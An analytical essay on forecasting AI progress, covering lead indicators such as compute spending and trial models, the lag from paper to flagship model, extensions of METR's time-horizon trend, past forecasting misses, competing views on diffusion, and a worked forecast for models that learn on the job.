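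Computing power has a better record on the narrow question of how a large model will score, given the results of smaller ones. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI says that it predicted GPT-4's final prediction error from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. It also predicted how well the model would do on a set of programming problems. But on a test of judging decisions without hindsight, earlier models had got worse as they grew, and GPT-4 reversed the trend. This is OpenAI's own account, though the company chose to report a case where the earlier trend failed to hold.

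The difference arises because prediction error is an average over all kinds of text. On the curve that Gundlach and colleagues fitted for the modern transformer, ten times as much computation cuts the reducible error by about 19%. The curve has no term for mathematics or biology, and a small change in the average can hide a large change in one skill.

Reasoning models show the limits of forecasting from chips and spending alone. GPT-4o scored only slightly higher than the original GPT-4 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, but o1 then solved eight times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o. A forecaster who tracked only chips and spending in mid-2024 would have expected better models, but would have had no particular reason to expect this jump in mathematics. To anticipate it, she also needed to read the papers on chain of thought and on training with checkable answers.

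Spending gives some warning of when general progress will arrive, because data centers take time to build. xAI says it got the first 100,000 chips at its Colossus site in Memphis running in 122 days in 2024, using an existing factory building. Construction of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, began in June 2024, and OpenAI said in September 2025 that the site was running. The two sites took about 4 and 15 months to build. Two or three months of training and a release delay of one to seven months bring the total to between 7 months and a little over 2 years. Chip orders and site permits may come earlier, but developers can cancel both.

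Investors and journalists can follow this spending. Listed companies report capital expenditure every quarter, and Epoch AI tracks large data centers using satellite images and permits. Neither source shows how the owner will divide the chips between training, experiments and serving users. A company with a popular product also buys chips to serve it, so a rise in capital expenditure can reflect a capability that already exists.

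Developers also don't always need a large data center to invent something useful. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett estimated the computation behind 36 innovations used to train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half could have been developed on eight H100 chips, or with no more computation than it took to train GPT-2. Among the innovations that needed substantial resources, the computation required doubled each year.

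Barnett's count gives every innovation equal weight. If most of the efficiency gain comes from a few changes whose benefit grows with scale, as Gundlach and colleagues estimate, the expensive half of the innovations could matter far more than the cheap half. Showing that a method works at scale also costs more than inventing it. So a laboratory's spending may be a poor guide to whether it will have a good idea, but a better guide to whether it can test ideas in large models.

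### Trial models, software and methods built around models

A developer that trains a mid-sized model with a new method has already spent money on it and shown that its own engineers can make it work. Moonshot moved Muon from the Moonlight model to its flagship in five months, and flagships with similar layers followed Kimi Linear and Qwen3-Next after five to nine months. But Mistral has so far kept attention in its flagships after releasing Codestral Mamba in July 2024, and Google has so far not moved diffusion into its main Gemini line after showing Gemini Diffusion in May 2025.

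Three of the five trials succeeded, far above the 5% rate for ordinary published methods, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 23% to 88%. The five also aren't a random sample, because trials that lead nowhere attract less notice. Text diffusion had a known weakness in quality when Google tried it, whereas the three successful trials matched or beat the older method in their developers' tests. A forecaster should probably give a trial model more weight when its developer reports a fair comparison with the method it would replace.

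Support in public software comes later but can be very specific. Code for Alibaba's Qwen3 models appeared in Hugging Face's Transformers library in March 2025, about a month before their release. Such code is strong evidence that a release is close, because developers want customers to be able to run an open-weight model on the day it is released. This indicator works only for open models. General support for a method may come after its first flagship use, so it is a better sign that other developers will soon adopt the method. For example, PyTorch added FlashAttention a month after Meta published the first Llama models.

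A different kind of engineering sign can appear years ahead in compound AI systems, which combine a model with other parts such as a search tool, special prompts or a second model. Schiestle and Imbrie (2025) argue in *AI System-to-Model Innovation*, a CSET brief, that communities building these systems can serve as early indicators of what the leading models will do, because developers sometimes find a way to train a single model to do the job without the extra parts. The original AlphaGo used one network to propose moves and another to evaluate positions, and AlphaGo Zero merged them into one. Chain-of-thought prompting began as a way of writing requests, and OpenAI later trained the behaviour into o1.

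Unlike spending, early demonstrations with prompts and tools can predict particular abilities. If people can get a model to perform a task with a clumsy arrangement of prompts and tools, the task is within reach, and developers have a target to train towards. AlphaGo Zero came 21 months after the AlphaGo paper, and o1-preview came 32 months after chain-of-thought prompting. Outsiders can also follow this work, since much of it needs only access to someone else's model.

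However, the brief's argument relies on examples that succeeded, and it doesn't count the systems that never became part of a model. DeepSeek, for example, tried to bring AlphaGo's tree search into the training of R1 and gave up. A forecaster in 2022 who expected every popular prompting trick to become part of a model would have been right about chain of thought and wrong about many others. The argument is a good reason to keep a list of candidates, but forecasters can't yet use it to assign a probability to each.

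### How the signals decay

An indicator can lose its value when the people it tracks change their behaviour. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on generative AI papers it considered strategic. If a method takes 14 months to go from a finished paper to a flagship model, a six-month embargo reduces the publicly visible lag to 8 months. Forecasters might then conclude that adoption had become faster, when they had only learned of the method later.

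Some research is never published. OpenAI, for example, has not published a paper explaining how it trained o1. ETO's *Documentation* for the Map of Science warns that ETO cannot know how much research remains unpublished, and that its data for the latest one to two years are incomplete. The public record is therefore least complete for the newest work at the richest laboratories, which is the work forecasters most want to see.

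Data sources for tracking research can also disappear. Septiandri and colleagues got their links between papers and code from the website Papers with Code, and the 2026 study of small forecasting models used benchmark results from the same site, which has since shut down. Another index offers similar benchmark results, but a forecaster who switches sources partway through a series may mistake a difference between the sources for a trend.

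Academic tests of AI models also go out of date quickly. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 papers that test language models in medicine, law, programming, education and science. It used Epoch AI's index to compare the best model in each paper with the best one available at the time of the test. The median gap was 10.45 points, and it widened by 4.07 points a year. If 8 points correspond to eight and a half months, as in the comparison of GPT-5 with GPT-5.5, the best model in the median paper was about eleven months behind.

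That figure is uncertain because most papers don't report when the test took place, so the audit had to estimate the date. In the 746 papers that gave a date and could be scored, the median gap was only 3.52 points, or less than four months. Perhaps the estimated dates were too late, or researchers careful enough to report a date also chose newer models. A study of medical papers, described in the first section, found a widening lag by a different measure, so the direction seems more certain than the size.

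Old test results mislead mainly when they show a failure, because newer models can usually do what an older one could, and the next release may also succeed at a task the older one failed. Yet about half of the abstracts in the audit stated their conclusions about "AI" in general. Only 21% of the full papers on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was turned on, a setting that can change a score greatly. A forecaster who reads that AI can't do something should first check which model failed, when, and with what settings.

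The number of papers that use a model is no better as an early sign. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, tracked how scientists used 62 language models and found that use peaked 4.0 years after release for models from 2019 and 1.5 years after release for models from 2023. Part of this drop comes from the method, because the data end in 2025 and the estimates leave out models whose use was still rising. They therefore could not include a 2023 model that will peak after four years. But even with a lag of 1.5 years, scientific use mostly confirms a capability long after developers have released it.

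Sarma and colleagues consider the automation of AI research the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains, and say that the top laboratories are best placed to measure it. Outsiders will find it hard to check because they depend on what those companies choose to disclose.

The table orders the indicators by the strength of the evidence that they predict capabilities, and by lead time where the evidence is about equally strong. The grades are judgements.

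| Indicator | What it predicts | Lead time | Evidence on capabilities | Can outsiders observe it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power and capital spending | General performance | 7 months to 2 years before release | Strong for average error, weak for particular abilities | Partly; the use of the chips is hidden |
| Language models that compare ideas | Which idea wins in its own paper | Before the first experiment | Moderate: 77% right on later pairs, untested on adoption | Yes, for published ideas |
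| A developer's trial model | Flagship use of a particular method | 5 to 9 months | Moderate: 3 of 5 cases | Yes, if the developer describes the design |
| Methods built around models | Particular abilities | About 2 to 3 years | Weak: chosen examples | Mostly |
| Patent citation networks | How fast a broad technology improves | Years | Weak for AI methods | Yes, after a delay |
| Support in public software | Release of a particular open model | Days to weeks | Weak: a few examples | Yes, for open models |
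| Links between concepts | What researchers will study together | 1 to 5 years | None; good evidence on attention | Yes, for published work |
| Fast-growing research clusters | Where paper counts will rise | 3 years | None; about 10% of early flags were right | Yes, but recent data are incomplete |
| Code and patents based on a paper | Practical use of research | Often none; they may follow flagship use | None | Partly; a main source has closed |
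| Academic tests and use of models | What older models could do | None; they trail release | Not a leading indicator | Yes, but dates and settings are often missing |

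## How the lags change forecasts of abilities and their dates

Indicators such as spending and trial models can raise or lower a forecast, but they don't produce a date. To get a date, a forecaster can extend a measured trend in what models do, or list the methods that an ability still needs and add a lag for each. A trend already includes past lags, so adding another counts the same delay twice.

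### Extending a trend

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of tasks that a model completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. In March 2025 METR reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every four months more recently. Sarma and colleagues cite its estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025. A working month is about 167 hours, or roughly five doublings from there. A model would complete half of month-long tasks by about October 2028 if the horizon doubles every seven months, or by about July 2027 if it doubles every four.

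Neither date needs a further adjustment for the lag between paper and product. The developers of every model on the curve used methods that were already months or years old, and the developers of 2028 will do the same. A forecaster who reads a promising paper also shouldn't add its expected gain to the trend, because the curve continues only if papers like it keep coming. To add it, she would need reason to think that the new method matters much more than the ones behind the trend, as reinforcement learning on checkable answers did for contest mathematics. Similarly, any speed-up that coding agents gave researchers in 2025 is already in the 2025 data, and only a further speed-up would bend the curve.

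The milestone that a trend predicts can change, though. METR's early results were mostly for publicly available models, so the trend roughly predicted dates of public release. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, above even the faster trend. Only selected organisations had access to that model, so a line through that point predicts when a developer will have a model, which the public may get much later or never.

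The date also depends on how often the model has to succeed. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that agents could reliably complete programming tasks of about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Half an hour is a tenth of the five hours at which a model succeeds half the time. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, so at the fast pace models would become reliable at a task about 13 months after they first succeed at it half the time, and at the slow pace about 23 months after. A firm that can't tolerate failure half the time should use the date for reliable success.

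A trend stops being useful for forecasting when its measure is no longer reliable. METR calls its results above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, and the one-month forecast depends on that part of the curve. The inputs to AI progress can also stop growing. Bengio and colleagues think progress to 2030 could plausibly slow because of bottlenecks in data or energy, continue at its present rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI speeds up AI research. Some abilities don't follow the curve at all. Models that answer expert-level science questions still struggle to count the objects in a picture, and a time horizon for software tasks can't be used to predict when that will change.

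Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario AI 2027, argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that a trend may hold even if an ability is beyond the reach of current methods. He says new methods have let progress continue when an old one stopped turning computing power into better results. If language models stall, he expects a few months of confusion while developers try the proposals they already have, and then progress from where it left off. The history of reasoning models suggests a longer wait. The first came two and a half years after STaR, and OpenAI's ordinary models barely improved on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index between March 2023 and November 2024. A pause of that length would barely show in a trend drawn over a decade, but it would make a forecast for a particular year wrong.

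### Listing the missing methods

The component approach suits an ability that has a known obstacle and no measured trend. Suppose the ability needs two new methods, each with a 50% chance of reaching a flagship model within two years. If those chances are independent, the chance that both arrive in time is 25%. The lags run at the same time, so the forecaster should use the later of the two dates. Adding the lags is right only if work on one method can't start until the other is finished.

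If either method would be enough, the chance is 75%. Forecasters often can't tell beforehand whether a list contains requirements or alternatives. In mid-2023, process reward models looked necessary for good mathematical reasoning, but DeepSeek later achieved it without them. Experts who know a field's obstacles well may list many of them and forecast dates that are too late, because researchers sometimes find a way around an obstacle without removing it.

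A component forecast also omits unpublished methods. Forecasters can only guess how often those appear. Alexander uses Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something that has lasted T years has a T / (T + x) chance of lasting x more years. The transformer is nine years old, so the rule gives a 50% chance of a comparable discovery within nine more years and a 25% chance within three (1 − 9/12). For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, it gives a 25% chance within about five years.

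A single gap is weak evidence for a rate, and Alexander's three years run to a discovery, not a product. He replies that developers spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT scaling up, which they have now done. He is probably right about the transformer, but Google had trained enormous mixtures of experts by early 2021, and three more years passed before a leading developer confirmed using one in its main line of models. If the lag is one to three years, his 25% point moves from three years for the discovery to between four and six for a working flagship model. The lag could also bring the date forward, because the transformer's successor may already be in print. Few readers in 2017 could have known that the transformer would be the landmark of its decade.

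### When the lag itself gets shorter

Suppose researchers publish one useful idea a month. Ideas take 30 months to reach models at first. Over the next 36 months of publications the lag falls steadily to 12 months, where it stays. An idea published in month s of that period has a lag of 30 − s/2, so it arrives in month

s + (30 − s/2) = 30 + s/2

| Published in month | Lag in months | Arrives in month |
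|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 12 | 24 | 36 |
| 24 | 18 | 42 |
| 36 | 12 | 48 |
| 48 | 12 | 60 |

Thirty-six months of ideas arrive within 18 months, between months 30 and 48. The flow doubles to two a month and then returns to one. More generally, if the lag changes by g months for each month of publication, the flow equals the rate of publication divided by 1 + g. Here g is −1/2. (If g fell below −1, newer ideas would overtake older ones.)

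Models stay 18 months further ahead than they would have been, but the faster growth is temporary. A forecaster in month 47 who assumes the past year's pace will continue for two more years expects 48 ideas, but only 25 arrive. Her error would be smaller in practice because ideas are only part of progress. If half of progress comes from computing power that keeps growing at its earlier rate, the measured trend steepens by half during the surge instead of doubling.

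Shortening the lag further can't repeat the effect for long, because a 12-month lag can fall by at most 12 months, which would add 12 more ideas. A lasting rise in the flow requires researchers, human or automated, to produce more useful ideas per month. The two causes can be distinguished by the age of the methods when they arrive. In the example, methods arriving in month 30 are 30 months old, while those arriving in month 48 are 12 months old. If researchers had doubled their output instead, the flow would have doubled with no change in the age of the methods.

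The methods in this history do become younger at adoption over time, though much of that trend comes from the bias against long lags in recent data. So some of the rapid progress since 2024 could be a temporary surge of this kind. The evidence is too limited to say how much, which is a reason to give some weight to a slower long-run trend even when the last two years fit a faster one.

### How earlier forecasts did

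In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, published forecasts he had commissioned through the platform Hypermind. One question concerned MATH, a set of high-school competition problems on which the best model then scored about 7%. The forecasters' median for the end of June 2022 was 12.7%, and they expected about 52% by 2025. At the end of June 2022, Google researchers announced that their model Minerva had scored 50.3%, nearly three years early.

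Minerva's results show that less than half of that miss came from a method the forecasters couldn't have known about. Google started from PaLM, its largest language model, which scored 8.8%. Further training on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics raised this to 33.6%, already more than twice the forecast. Sampling many solutions to each problem and taking the most common answer raised it to 50.3%. The paper that introduced this kind of voting over written-out reasoning came out in March 2022, so nobody could have listed the method the previous August. Voting accounts for 17 of the 42 points between PaLM and Minerva. The other 25 came mainly from training on relevant text, an old idea that Google applied to a much larger model.

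In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on earlier questions, put the chance of this happening by 2025 at 2.3%, and specialists put it at 8.6%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-level scores in July 2025. The founding papers on chain of thought and STaR were already public when the forecasters answered. They might have read every relevant paper and still given low odds, because nobody knew how well the methods would work with stronger models. In 2026 the institute said that recent benchmark results suggested the median member of its newer expert panel was still substantially underestimating progress.

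People remember famous forecasting misses more easily than routine successes, and the errors on Steinhardt's questions did not all run in the same direction. Progress on resisting deliberately distorted images was slower than forecasters expected. Forecasters also did well on whether transformers would last. On tests of what leading models can do, however, they mostly predicted too little progress. Unforeseen methods explain perhaps less than half of the error on MATH, and more of it came from underestimating what familiar methods could do at larger scale.

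Social effects are harder to forecast than the technology itself, and accuracy about when abilities will arrive is little evidence of accuracy about when they will affect society. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote an essay in 2021 called "What 2026 looks like". Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, call its predictions about the technology eerily accurate but say its predictions about society were mostly not even in the right direction, which Kokotajlo has conceded.

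### Slow diffusion, fast trends and sudden arrival

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be slow and gradual even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. They divide the path from a method to its effects into four stages, which Narayanan illustrates in *AI as Normal Technology*: a method (language models), a product (an AI code editor), early adoption (individuals making simple apps for themselves) and adaptation by society (extreme personalisation). Each stage has its own speed limit. Developers can improve a model quickly, but people have to learn what to do with it, and organisations and laws have to change.

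Their best argument is that the remaining limits often lie outside the technology. Air traffic control still uses equipment from the middle of the last century, although everyone can see the drawbacks, and a more capable AI model wouldn't change that. In many jobs, earlier computers already sped up the steps that AI speeds up now, while regulation holds back the others. In law, both sides can use AI to write more, so much of each side's gain is offset by the other's. Prospect summarises the expectation as most fields taking decades, not months, to change. They also point out that a capability breakthrough tomorrow wouldn't count against their view.

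The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, published AI 2027 in April 2025. Its forecasts extend trends such as METR's time horizon to the point where AI can do the work of AI researchers, then estimate how much faster research goes from there. This approach doesn't require naming the missing methods. Slow diffusion is also less of a problem for AI research, because a developer can use its own model internally as soon as it works, without customers, regulators or a public release. If internal use is enough to speed up research, the slow adoption of AI by hospitals has little bearing on when much stronger systems exist. The main weakness is inferring from a task horizon that AI can do a whole job, since METR's tasks are tidier than most research and its measure has reached its ceiling.

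In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) doubts that language models, or continued trends in them, will lead to superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people in essentially all domains. He expects a different kind of learning algorithm, closer to the human brain's, in "probably 5 to 25 years". The brain shows that such an algorithm exists. Its design has to fit in a small genome, and people used that same design to learn to farm, do mathematics and fly to the Moon. He thinks training a human-level system this way might take about one gaming chip, a thousandth or less of what GPT-4 needed.

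Byrnes's forecast of little warning depends on how such a system would learn. Language models become useful early by imitating human text. A brain-like system would have to reach human-level understanding almost from scratch, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned board games by playing itself. For years, language models would be better at everything it could do, so few people would care about it. Whatever finally made it useful would also take it past human level. He guesses that going from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence would require at most 30 person-years of research and take between zero and two years. He expects that developers would still be experimenting then and would not have released anything.

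A reply to the post accepts that a new paradigm is possible but expects weaker versions first. People would run inefficient early versions on large clusters, combine them with language models and add imitation to get results sooner. Based on systems related to AlphaZero, the reply estimates that going from a skilled human player to a strongly superhuman one, a gain of 5.5 standard deviations of human skill, takes 30 to 300 times as much computation. It expects slower returns in practice, 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase, which would mean roughly 40,000 times as much computation for the same gain. If the largest training runs grow four- to fivefold a year, as Epoch AI has estimated, the first estimate corresponds to about two to four years of growth and the second to about seven.

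Those years matter only if the early version already fills the largest clusters. If Byrnes is right about the gaming chip, a company could multiply the computation by 300 in an afternoon. The dispute therefore depends on whether researchers find a version that needs a lot of computation before one that needs little. The history of earlier methods supports the reply, since state space models, text diffusion and mixtures of experts all had public, inferior versions for years. However, these methods added to or competed with existing ones in language modelling, where partial success was easy to measure. A method can also look useless until shortly before it works, as reinforcement learning did on DeepSeek's small models. Forecasters should give a sudden arrival some probability, though nothing in the record supports a jump as large as the one Byrnes describes.

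### Adoption by firms and regulated sectors

Adoption looks fast when measured by the number of users. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week and AI has spread faster than the personal computer did. In some countries more than half the population uses AI, while the share is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people don't necessarily use the capabilities they have access to. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason before answering, less than 1% of users turned to them on a given day. That figure matches one that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave for free users in August 2025, but the share among Plus subscribers was 7%. Days after GPT-5 began to choose the mode automatically, he put the shares at 7% of free users and 24% of Plus subscribers.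 So a good part of the delay came from making users pick the model from a menu, which OpenAI fixed with a software update. Such an update won't remove other causes of slow adoption, such as liability law.

Estimates of how many firms use AI vary by survey. VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts* (2026) puts enterprise adoption at 88%, citing Stanford's AI Index. The US Census Bureau, which surveys businesses of all sizes, found that the share using AI rose from 18% to 22% over eight months ending in 2026. Large companies are more likely to use AI somewhere, and a single team using a chatbot may be enough for a company to count as an adopter. If the Census share kept rising by half a percentage point a month, half of American firms would use AI by about early 2031.

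Unreliability is one reason for firms to hold back from using agents. According to VentureBeat, agents still fail about one in three attempts on structured benchmarks. If a job consists of three such tasks and the failures are independent, the agent finishes it about 30% of the time. A firm then has to check the agent's work or redesign the job, which takes longer than buying a subscription.

Adoption of AI can be widespread but shallow, as it is in medicine. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but the count included software that transcribes dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Two surveys from before the current models can't establish a trend, but they show that doctors adopted a clerical tool much faster than one that affects their judgement. Malpractice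 liability, professional codes and medical device regulation all encourage that caution.

This evidence supports forecasts of slow change in regulated work and in whole organisations. It gives less support to forecasts of a decades-long wait in office software, where vendors can add new abilities to products people already use.

### Which lag each side means

| | From idea to working system | From working system to public release | From release to wide use |
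|---|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Could stay fast | Already short for most products | Often decades |
| AI Futures Project | Follows the trends, then speeds up as AI does research | Matters less, because developers use models internally | Can come after the decisive changes |
| Byrnes | Years of obscurity, then 0 to 2 years | Probably no release before superintelligence | None before superintelligence |

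In much of their argument, Narayanan and Kapoor and the AI Futures Project are discussing different dates, either when models gain an ability or when its use changes how institutions work. A model could do a month's programming in 2027 and hospitals could still work much as before in 2035. In a joint statement in November 2025, people from both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrived, and that strong AGI in the near future would not be normal.

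Forecasters disagree about how long the lag between an idea and a working system will be if AI begins to improve itself. The AI Futures Project expects automated research to shorten this lag a great deal. Narayanan and Kapoor think the AI community is nowhere close to such self-improvement, and that better designs can't overcome the external bottlenecks to building powerful systems. Byrnes also disagrees with the AI Futures Project about this lag, because he expects abilities to rise sharply without any help from automated research. The 2026 data on time horizons and on AI's share of research are relevant to the dispute over self-improvement, but they are of little use for forecasting how hospitals will use AI. For that, forecasters need repeated surveys of what people use AI to do.

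A survey of researchers gave median dates of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues, who cite the survey, say the later milestone also requires economic deployment, but both questions told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. The 69-year gap comes mostly from asking about occupations instead of tasks, so forecasters should not add it to a capability forecast as a deployment lag. The 2047 median was also 13 years earlier than the median in a survey conducted one year before.

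### A worked forecast

The parameters of today's language models normally stay fixed while people use them, so an assistant retains information from last month's work mainly by storing notes and rereading them. The forecast is for a general model that learns on the job by updating its parameters from experience. For the forecast to come true, the model must complete at least 20% more of a firm's new tasks after three months there than the same model with notes alone, without losing its other skills.

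There is no trend data for this ability, so the forecast has to start from its component methods. Google's Titans, published at the end of 2024, has a memory module that keeps learning while the model reads. Researchers at MIT proposed in June 2025 that a model write its own training examples, and a Meta team proposed in October 2025 to update only a small part of a large memory. For a method that has drawn attention and held up elsewhere, the adjusted survival estimate suggested a 25% chance of flagship use within two years of the paper, and roughly half that in the following two years. Some of the first two years, when adoption is most likely, has already passed for these methods, so a 15% chance for each by December 2028 seems fair.

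If the three were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.85³, or 39%. But they share two obstacles. New learning tends to damage old skills, and a server can't easily process many customers together if each has different parameters. These shared obstacles lower the estimate to about 30%. If two-thirds of adopted methods are good enough to meet the definition, the chance falls to 20%. There might also be a separate 12% chance that an unpublished or unforeseen method meets it. The combined chance within two years is 1 − 0.8 × 0.88, or about 30%.

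If that chance stays at 30% for every two years, the median date for public availability is late 2030. But the historical lags come mostly from before AI did much AI research. If automation makes everything go twice as fast, the median is late 2028. The middle row of the table gives the two cases equal weight.

| | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exists at a developer | September 2027 | April 2029 | March 2032 |
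| Publicly available | January 2028 | August 2029 | July 2032 |
| Used by a quarter of US firms | January 2030 | August 2031 | July 2034 |

The survival estimate runs from paper to flagship use, so it already includes the release delay. The first row therefore subtracts four months, the middle of the one-to-seven-month range for recent models, and the second row needs no adjustment. The third row adds two years. At the Census pace, AI of any kind will reach a quarter of American firms a little over four years after ChatGPT's release, but a new ability can spread faster inside products that firms already have. Hospitals need a separate, later date, because a system that keeps changing after approval is hard to regulate.

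The months are more precise than the evidence supports, and readers can replace the judgements used as inputs with their own. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably move the last row later and leave the others unchanged. The AI Futures Project would put more weight on the fast case. If Byrnes is right and this idea is part of his new paradigm, all the rows could have the same date, or the last two might never apply. A mid-sized trial model from a leading developer would change the forecast most. Three of the five earlier trials led to a flagship model within nine months, so a fair comparison showing no loss of old skills would justify moving the forecast date for public availability to within a year of the trial.
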